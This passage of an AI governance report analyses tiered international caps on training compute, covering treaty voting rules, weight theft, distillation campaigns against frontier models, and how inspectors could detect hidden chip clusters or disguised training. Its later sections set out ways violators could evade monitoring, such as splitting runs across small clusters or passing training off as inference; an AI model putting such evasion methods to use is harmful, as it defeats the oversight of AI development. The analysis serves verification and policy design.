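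Heim and Koessler mention another automatic rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at any given time. In a tiered regime the largest model would be the joint lab's, so the cap would rise whenever the lab trained a larger one. The lab would keep a tenfold advantage in compute, but the cap could rise without limit.

### A two-year lag

A lag rule also ties the cap to the joint lab's work, but adds a delay for testing. Capped developers may do what the lab did N years earlier, provided the lab has held and tested the resulting models throughout that time and found no reason to withhold them. None of the draft treaties described above contains such a rule, so the example here rests on assumptions.

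Let N be 2. The lab trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in year 0 and quadruples its largest run every year, the rate at which training compute was growing when Heim and Koessler wrote. Methods improve tenfold a year for everyone. In year 2 the first model completes its tests, and the cap moves to 10²⁷ FLOP. By then the lab is training with 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and appears to be two years ahead.

The lab's real lead is much shorter. With year 2 methods, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP matches a run of 10²⁹ with year 0 methods. That is a hundred times the compute that went into the model the lab tested, and more than the equivalent of 4 × 10²⁸ that the lab reached in year 1. Compute and methods together improve the lab's models fortyfold a year, so its sixteenfold advantage amounts to about nine months.

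To release only what the lab has tested for two years, states must divide the old figure by 100, the gain from two years of progress in methods in this case. The table compares the two versions. The last column applies the corrected rule to a lab that trains nothing more capable after year 2.

| Year | Joint lab's largest run, if it continues | Cap without correction | Corrected cap | Corrected cap if the lab pauses after year 2 |
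|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

If the lab pauses, capped developers match its best model in year 4. After that, the cap has to fall tenfold a year to keep them at that level. A lab that needed more than two years to solve a safety problem would therefore lose its whole lead, unless it could also refuse to release the model.

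Commercial developers would know two years ahead roughly what they could train, and could order chips accordingly. But they would all reach each new level on the same day, so they would compete mainly on price, efficiency and service. Their models would be two years behind the best in the world, whereas the best open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. They would also have a reason to press the joint lab to move faster and finish its tests sooner, since its progress would set the pace of theirs.

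Attackers would get each dangerous capability two years after the lab did, so the value of the rule depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Two years should be enough to repair most flaws in widely used software, although many old devices never receive updates. It might also be enough to develop a vaccine against one known disease, but probably not to prepare for every disease that a model could help someone design. If no defence is possible, the delay only postpones the harm. Defenders also gain little if the lab's secrecy prevents them from using its models.

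### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members need approval from the project, Intelsat for AGI, for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. According to a note in the draft, this threshold might change as people learn more about AI and algorithms improve, and the change "is up to Intelsat for AGI". Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and all others need a simple majority. The list of major decisions includes choosing the contractor, releasing weights and amending the treaty, but not changing the threshold or approving a member's run above it.

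On a plain reading, the United States could move the threshold alone with its 52 per cent. It could lower the threshold when a British or Japanese company came close, then approve an American company's run and refuse the foreign one. The remaining founders, with 15 per cent between them, could object but not block the decision. The condition for non-members to stay in good standing is written as 10²⁷ FLOP, with no mention that the figure may vary. Read literally, if the United States cut the members' threshold to 10²⁶, non-members could still train with ten times as much compute as members without asking for approval.

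The draft could be read differently, because major decisions "include" the listed items, so the list may be incomplete. It also covers enforcement of the project's agreements, which might extend to refusing a run. But the draft seems to leave the threshold to the project so that it can change without an amendment. The policy governing the project's own AI development needs a supermajority, so members would need wider agreement on the lab's safety rules than on the limit for its rivals.

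Adding the threshold to the list might not be enough. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent reserved for later investors and only the remaining 77 per cent counted, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which guards against this, but the treaty text omits that condition.

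The real Intelsat restrained its largest member more firmly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964 but needed another 12.5 per cent for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could then pass the decision with their votes even if the Europeans opposed it. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, and from 1973 the American share could not exceed 40 per cent. A similar sixty-day rule for the cap would give allies a say without letting them delay an urgent cut indefinitely.

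MIRI's draft lets the Director-General of its technical agency change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change. A developer whose training run exceeded a newly lowered threshold could therefore pause for a month and resume if either government vetoed the change.

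### Advice from a competitor

Those voting on the cap will depend on the joint lab for much of the evidence, and the lab has an interest in the result. A low cap protects its lead and makes it the only place where ambitious researchers can work at the frontier. In Forethought's plan, the project would also sell access to its models and share the profits among its investors, so the governments voting on the cap could earn more when capped developers had less to sell. The project could instead be biased toward a higher cap, for instance if its contractor had its own business below the cap. Under a lag rule, the lab could hold its rivals back by never finishing its tests.

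Miotti's agency would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would set the limit on everyone else and judge its own evidence for lifting the ban.

Intelsat faced a version of this problem. Its first agreements ruled out rival satellite systems, but those of 1973 created a procedure for consulting Intelsat on whether a new system would cause it "significant economic harm". According to a US Federal Communications Commission order reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, Intelsat judged this case by case and developed no numerical test, so applicants could not know in advance what would count as harm. The order is not evidence that Intelsat blocked rivals unfairly, because Intelsat had approved the systems the order covered. In a later law on Intelsat's privatisation, published as OpenJurist's *47 USC 763a*, Congress barred the use of technical coordination to impair competition and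 required coordination to follow the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, instead of Intelsat's own.

States could ask the joint lab for test results without asking it to recommend a cap. A separate panel would propose the cap, using criteria agreed in advance, and capped developers could challenge the evidence before the vote. The panel would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them would have worked for the lab or its competitors.

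### How fast the law can move

An ordinary treaty amendment generally binds only the states that accept it, so a state that prefers the old limit can decline the new one. Amending a treaty is also slow. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 to cover another group of refrigerant gases. It took effect in January 2019, and the United States joined only in 2022.

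The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for substances already on its lists. A party proposes a new limit at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit needs no ratification and normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

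An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's double majority, counting states that host capped developers separately from those that do not. It would need much shorter notice periods, though. The ozone treaty was also easier to tighten because industry could develop substitutes for CFCs. States should list every quantity they might want to limit, including inference compute, from the start. Under the ozone treaty, an adjustment can tighten the limit on a listed substance but cannot add a new one, and an AI treaty with the same rule would need a full amendment to limit anything it had left out.

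The European Union can act faster because the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Heim and Koessler find the Act's guidance on when to change the threshold flawed because it mentions hardware efficiency, which does not make models at the threshold more dangerous, and omits better knowledge of which models are risky. The procedure also depends on institutions that an international lab would lack, above all an elected parliament that can revoke the delegated power.

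The last column of the table shows how much a cap would erode during each delay if methods improved tenfold a year.

| Procedure | Who decides | Delay | Erosion of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order in MIRI's draft | Director-General, for thirty days | None | None |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | 1.8- to 3.2-fold |
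| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | About 12 months after proposal | 10-fold |
| Ordinary amendment, as at Kigali | Each state for itself | 26 months after adoption | More than 150-fold |

### Cutting a cap on work under way

Raising a cap makes nobody's existing work illegal. The United States loosened its limits on South Korea's missiles several times before dropping them in 2021, and no missile had to be scrapped. Lowering a cap, however, can make a training run illegal partway through. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵, and states cut the cap to 10²⁴ when the run is a third complete. The run has already used three times the compute that the new cap allows.

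If a cut in the cap forces a company to delete a model it is still training, the company loses everything it has spent on the run, and its government will probably oppose the cut. If the company may finish, every developer that hears of a coming cut will start the largest run still allowed, and states will get more of the models they wanted to prevent. States could also stop the run and let the company keep the unfinished weights. That would limit the damage to both the company and the states, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody secretly resumed the training.

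Finished models are a bigger problem. Under Miotti's ban on possession and use, each cut would outlaw products that people had bought legally. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded its proposed limit by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so MIRI considers it impossible to stop people from using them and limits only further training. Under this rule, the public could keep using the best existing models after a cut.

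Raising the cap too far may therefore do permanent damage, while cutting it too far usually delays progress by some months and costs some money. This is a reason to make cuts easier to pass than increases, for example by requiring a simple majority for a cut and two-thirds for an increase. If one state holds most of the votes, a cut should also need the support of several others, or that state could use cuts against the other states' companies. To prevent a last-minute rush of training runs, a cut could apply to any run that developers had not declared by the day it was proposed.

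## How capability leaks from the joint lab to capped developers

A cap limits only the models that developers train for themselves. Even if states always set the cap at the right level, capped developers could copy a stronger model, imitate its answers, hire the people who built it or use it to do their research.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the joint lab's weights immediately gets everything the model can do. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and a little further training can remove its safeguards. A capped developer could hide the theft from inspectors who check only total training FLOP by using the stolen model's answers to train a model that stays under the cap.

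How hard the weights are to steal depends on the attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced a scale of five security levels in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading AI companies are at about level 3, which should disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

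Forethought's draft treaty requires models that even a state's hackers could not steal, but nobody seems close to level 5 security. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that labs are not on track to have even the option of it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching it could take five years of research.

The known security lapses are less serious than a theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to Security Management, Anthropic investigated claims in April 2026 that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that the company had withheld from the public. Neither incident is a confirmed theft of a frontier model, but that is only mildly reassuring because a state that had stolen one would have every reason to keep it secret.

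A joint lab could get government help with security that companies lack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop states from stealing model weights. But Forethought notes that an international project could be harder to secure than a purely American one because it would involve more parties.

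Hausenloy and colleagues want an air gap between MAGIC's sensitive systems and the internet. This would block remote theft, but not theft by an employee with access to the machines. It would also prevent the lab from selling the model online unless it put another copy on connected machines, and thieves would target that copy.

Forethought proposes, if it is technically feasible, to encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. With nine founders, that means six. The main purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the model, but six of the other eight founders could also unlock it without American consent, and any four could keep it locked. Encryption protects a stored model much better than one in use, because chips normally calculate with unencrypted weights. A training run uses and changes the weights continually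 for months, and during that time a thief inside the data centre could copy them without the founders' agreement.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The weaker model picks up skills from the stronger one, especially if the developer can collect the step-by-step reasoning behind the answers.

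Training a model on a stronger model's answers fits easily under most training caps. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even MIRI's draft, which limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, would allow ten thousand times as much.

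Companies now collect answers on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, with 100,000 queries in Google's case, according to Lawfare. The table gives later figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The daily averages assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

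| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model once on all of them would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That would exceed MIRI's limit on post-training but would be less than a fiftieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

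Distillers also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made these counts itself, and it supports the American chip export controls that such accusations help to justify. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified the figures it reproduces from Anthropic's earlier disclosures. But MeriTalk reports that three US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. Distillation is certainly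 common, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data using models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The timing gives the second view some support. By SCSP's approximate figures, the best Chinese models were 26 points behind the American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023 and only 3 behind in January 2025. The US agencies trace the distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the campaigns unless they began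 much earlier. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about 9 points.

Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Providers can limit it further. Anthropic, for example, shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, blocks suspicious requests and asks some users to prove their identity. Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model. If a joint lab blocked distillers, they would have no equally capable rival to switch to, but they could still try its older models, so the lab would have to protect those as well as its newest.

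Even if a lab blocks suspicious accounts, developers can buy other people's conversations with its model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic found in its own research that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, so refusing dangerous questions is not enough. It also found that the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

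The surest way for the joint lab to prevent distillation is not to sell access to its model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

### People who leave

Staff who leave the joint lab know which methods worked and which experiments failed, and knowing the failures is just as useful. A new employer could start using that knowledge within weeks, though it would still have to train its own model below the cap. Some departing employees also take documents. The FAR.AI talk mentions an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents about chip design.

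MAGIC would divide its scientists into compartments, monitor their private lives, and bind them to secrecy under threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would keep them from joining similar projects afterwards. Compartments limit what most employees can take with them, but some people have to put the parts together, and capped developers would pay the most to hire them.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how long a non-compete clause should last. If the joint lab's methods are three years ahead, a scientist who joins a company when a one-year clause expires can still save it about two years of work. Member states would also have to make the clauses enforceable. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most of them.

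Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. The project hid the atomic bomb from the public but not from the Soviet Union, which received design details from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation. A joint lab would have staff from many member states, most of whom would eventually go home.

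### Methods that others publish or rediscover

A published method is available to everyone at once and stays useful. If the joint lab finds a way to train equally capable models with a third of the compute and the method becomes public, capped developers gain as much as if states had tripled the cap. With methods improving tenfold a year, that one leak would use up nearly six months of the cap's margin.

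Even safety research can leak capability. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways to get the same performance from smaller, more predictable models, and they warn that developers could use those methods to make the largest existing models much stronger. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Vetting is hard because the same method often improves both safety and usefulness. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies then used to turn text predictors into popular chatbots.

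Secrecy may only delay the spread of a method. OpenAI released an early version of o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its training method. DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Either way, every competitor could see from o1's release that the approach worked. If a joint lab sold or even demonstrated its models, capped developers would get the same kind of hint.

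### The joint lab's model as a research assistant

A capped developer with access to the joint lab's model could use it to write training code, design practice tasks, filter data and suggest better methods. None of this requires training the developer's own model to imitate the stronger one, as distillation does. Better methods could also take the developer past the best model it can use, which distillation cannot do.

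Developers already use models this way. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build its model-development infrastructure and reinforcement-learning tasks, and to advance its research on model design. Zhipu had Claude score training data, write tasks and judge its models' answers. SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic does not estimate how much faster this made their research.

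A capped developer can use the joint lab's model to help with AI development for as long as it has access, and it keeps whatever it discovers. The main limit is the number of chips it has for testing the model's suggestions. Rules against using the model this way would be hard to enforce, because a bank could also ask it to speed up a piece of software.

If the joint lab sold access, it would also lose most of the research advantage of having the best model, because capped developers could use the same model for their own research.

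### Access as part of the cap

Shared methods and research assistance matter more to the regime's design than theft or departing staff. Better security reduces theft without taking away anything the lab offers its members. But members would support the lab partly to get its research and models, and developers can use both without breaking the rule against training above the cap. Using them would also speed up improvements in everyone's methods, so states would have to lower the cap sooner.

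Access to the joint lab's model can defeat the cap even if capped developers learn nothing from it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. A company with legal access to the joint lab's model could do this openly and sell capabilities that it is not allowed to train. The treaty would therefore need rules on resale, distillation and AI research as well as on training. Before selling a model, states should also test it with its safeguards removed, since a distilled copy would lack them. Forethought would offer "restricted" access as a reward to states that comply, but does not specify the restrictions.

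To enforce such rules, the lab would have to monitor what customers do. Anthropic's investigators found live credentials for a Russian government database in traffic that DeepSeek had forwarded, and surveillance footage from outside Chinese military sites in traffic that Moonshot had forwarded. A joint lab that monitored its customers as closely would see its competitors' trade secrets and its members' state secrets, so some governments would refuse to use it.

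The lab's lead shrinks as it shares more. Suppose capped developers need three months to distil a model once they can use it. If the lab sells its newest model immediately, it can count on a lead of only about three months in the skills that distillation copies well. If it sells only models that are at least two years old, capped developers relying on distillation alone would be 27 months behind. But members would then have to wait at least two years to use the best models they were paying for.

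MAGIC compromises by sharing results with its members but not the advanced research behind them. Sharing a new medicine gives away much less than sharing the model that helped find it, because nobody can learn how to train AI from the medicine's formula. But the lab would still decide which medicines to look for. Governments that want to choose which problems the model works on will press for access to the model itself, and the lab will lose some of its lead each time it agrees.

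## Detecting forbidden training and hidden computing capacity

A capped developer or a government could obtain capability through leaks, or secretly train a model larger than the cap allows. Such training takes many chips, which use electricity, give off heat and come from a handful of factories, so inspectors have physical evidence to look for. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, starts from the principle that inspectors must control computing capacity anywhere there is enough to break an agreement.

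Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. The cap must fall as training methods improve, and they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as it does. They consider only technical feasibility, so disputes over sovereignty or trade secrets could stop inspectors sooner.

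### Monitored sites

States would declare most of their data centres when they joined. Under the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-proof cameras would monitor the site, instruments would measure power use and network traffic, and operators would declare what they were using the chips for.

Inspectors check these declarations by repeating some of the work. A developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector can load one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer falsified one stretch in twenty, inspectors who repeated sixty chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of hitting at least one false stretch. Repeating the work only confirms that the declared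 training took place, so inspectors also need the cameras and power records to establish that the chips did nothing else.

Chips might eventually report their own activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that developing mechanisms secure against a capable state that fears being caught would take two to five years. Current chips lack these mechanisms, and owners can decline software updates that would add weaker versions. The regime would therefore depend heavily on people inside data centers in its first years.

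If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. As a last resort, inspectors can cut power to the whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this fallback in judging the first task solvable. A lower cap does not undermine the fallback, because inspectors watch every chip individually. But it raises the cost, since more sites then have enough chips to break the rules.

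### New chips

Inspectors can follow new chips because few companies make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track.

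MIRI's draft turns this into detailed rules. States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so nobody can write chips off as scrap and repair them elsewhere. The rules for factory equipment are stricter than those for chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state long after that state left the agreement. According to the draft, China's supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access there too. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

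A falling cap might eventually make secret chip factories worthwhile, because a violator could manage with fewer and simpler chips. Today such a factory would be too large and complex to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then it would be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

If inspectors kept track of all new chips, hidden stocks could not grow and would slowly wear out. Inspectors would then mainly need to look for hidden chips that existed when the regime began. The longer states wait to set up a regime, the more of these chips there will be to find.

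### Hidden chips

Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's frontier AI chips from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found the sites housing about 3 million of 20.2 million chips, or 15 per cent. It looked only for large facilities, so a government with access to sales records and spies should do much better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building. It could not trace the other 4.5 million or so to a named company, but it attributed 1.12 million of them to China.

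Much of this remainder probably belongs to smaller companies that investigators could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Smuggling makes the count harder. MIRI's drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites can find the largest sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, but they fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a large array of cooling equipment stands out. A thousand H100s need only chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets,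 and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for satellite detection comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Because the limit depends on heat, more computing power will fit under it as chips become more efficient. If new chips did three times as much work per watt, 30,000 H100-equivalents would fit under 10 megawatts.

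Electricity records provide a second clue. A data centre draws nearly constant power, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. MIRI suggests sending inspectors to every smelter to check that it hasn't been converted into a data centre. That is practical for sites that use as much power as a small city. But 100 kilowatts is enough to run a hundred H100s, and millions of commercial customers in the United States alone have similar demand. An owner could also avoid utility records by generating power on site.

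Inspectors might learn more from people. A large hidden site needs engineers, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, and other researchers might notice if leading colleagues stopped publishing or appearing in public. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers recommends whistleblower protections as an easy first step that needs no new technology. But smaller sites need fewer people, so this source also becomes less useful as the cap falls.

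All these estimates become less certain when a state is hiding something. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Military sites are an obvious place to look, but they are the hardest to enter, and *The Closing Window* warns that governments may refuse to open them. It also warns that governments may stockpile chips if they expect restrictions. Yet two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *Keep the Future Human* and *Building the Pause Button*, list no method for finding hidden capacity.

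### How long a hidden cluster needs

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how fast it can train. Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. Then

training time in seconds = training compute / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

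| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Large cooling plant on a small building |
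| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | A very large industrial site |

A high cap is much easier to police than a low one. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could finish a forbidden run in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss, whereas under a cap of 10²⁷ it would need about 100,000 chips to finish within a year.

As training methods improve, secret projects become smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. A state willing to train in secret for 290 days would need 100,000 H100s. If methods improve tenfold a year, it would need 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. The project would then no longer need an industrial site and could fit in a building with chillers the size of a hospital's. Inspectors could still visit declared sites and chip factories, because their locations are known.

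These times also explain why MIRI's draft allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed here, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates two years, because it assumes that developers use 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, and run the chips at half their peak speed. On either estimate, a cluster this small is too slow to be much use for a forbidden run.

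The limit also exempts most private owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. A lower limit would give more protection, but the drafters expect even clusters of under a hundred chips to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because smaller limits would be increasingly impractical to enforce, though they think the limit may one day have to fall to 8.

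The drafters also set a timetable for the search. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The drafters estimate that clusters of those sizes could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2, 11.7, 117 and 731 days, so each deadline comes just before an illegal run could finish. However, the agreement's article on chips sets a different deadline of 120 days for every cluster above the limit.

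### Legal training beside illegal training

Forbidden training is harder to detect under a tiered regime than under a ban. Under MIRI's draft, most large sites would only run existing models. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require connections slow enough to make large training runs impractical. MIRI's *Summary* of its conference papers describes another proposal, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, to look for disguised training in chip measurements, since chips behave differently when they do different work.

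Both methods distinguish training from inference, but capped developers would have fast connections and train legally every day. An inspector who detected training would still have to find out how much compute the run had used and whether it had started from scratch or from an older model. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

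Inspectors would also have little time. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in just under three days. If the run continued into a fourth day, it would be illegal, but the chips, power use and network traffic would look the same as before. Inspectors could catch this only if each run had a meter that the developer could not reset.

Small monitoring errors matter at a site of that size, which performs about 10²⁶ useful FLOP in 29 days. If monitoring wrongly classed a tenth of this as inference, a developer could hide 10²⁵ FLOP of training every month and train a model at twice the cap in two months.

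Shutting down a site is also a less credible threat in a tiered regime than under a ban. Even under a ban, *The Closing Window* treats powering off chips as a last resort, because it ends the income from running existing models. In a tiered regime, a shutdown would also stop a company's legal training, perhaps because of an ambiguous power reading, while the joint lab carried on. The company's government would have good reason to object. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in the first task depends on inspectors being able to shut down a site whenever they are unsure, so it applies less fully to a tiered regime.

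The joint lab needs inspection too. Training above the cap is legal at its sites, so a member government could try to pass off a national project as the lab's work. Someone outside the lab would have to confirm that the lab ordered each large run and that nobody else took the resulting weights.

### Runs divided between sites, companies and dates

The times in the table assume all the chips are in one place. In an ordinary training run, chips exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let groups of chips train separate copies of a model for many steps before combining them, so internet connections may be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way across continents. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

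A violator could split a training run across several sites and tolerate the lost efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run split among 20 data centres and argues that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30 per cent more. Splitting a run could also get around the 16-chip limit. A 16-chip cluster performs 2 × 10²³ useful FLOP a year, so about 50 clusters could together reach 10²⁵ in a year. With 30 per cent more compute to cover the losses, a state would need 65 clusters, costing about $33 million at 2025 prices.

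A limit on unmonitored clusters therefore has to count linked clusters as one. MIRI's draft does so for chips that share a site, have fast links between them or work together over a network. It also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had no memory limit. The limit makes it harder for each small cluster to hold its own copy of a large model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the permitted 1,280 gigabytes would hold a model of around 80 billion weights. Clusters could still divide a larger model between them, but they would have to communicate more.

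Inspectors would need other ways to detect separate clusters working together. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent violator might disguise them. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into distributed training. That restriction would be harder to justify in a tiered regime, where a company with several data centres might want to use them together for a legal run.

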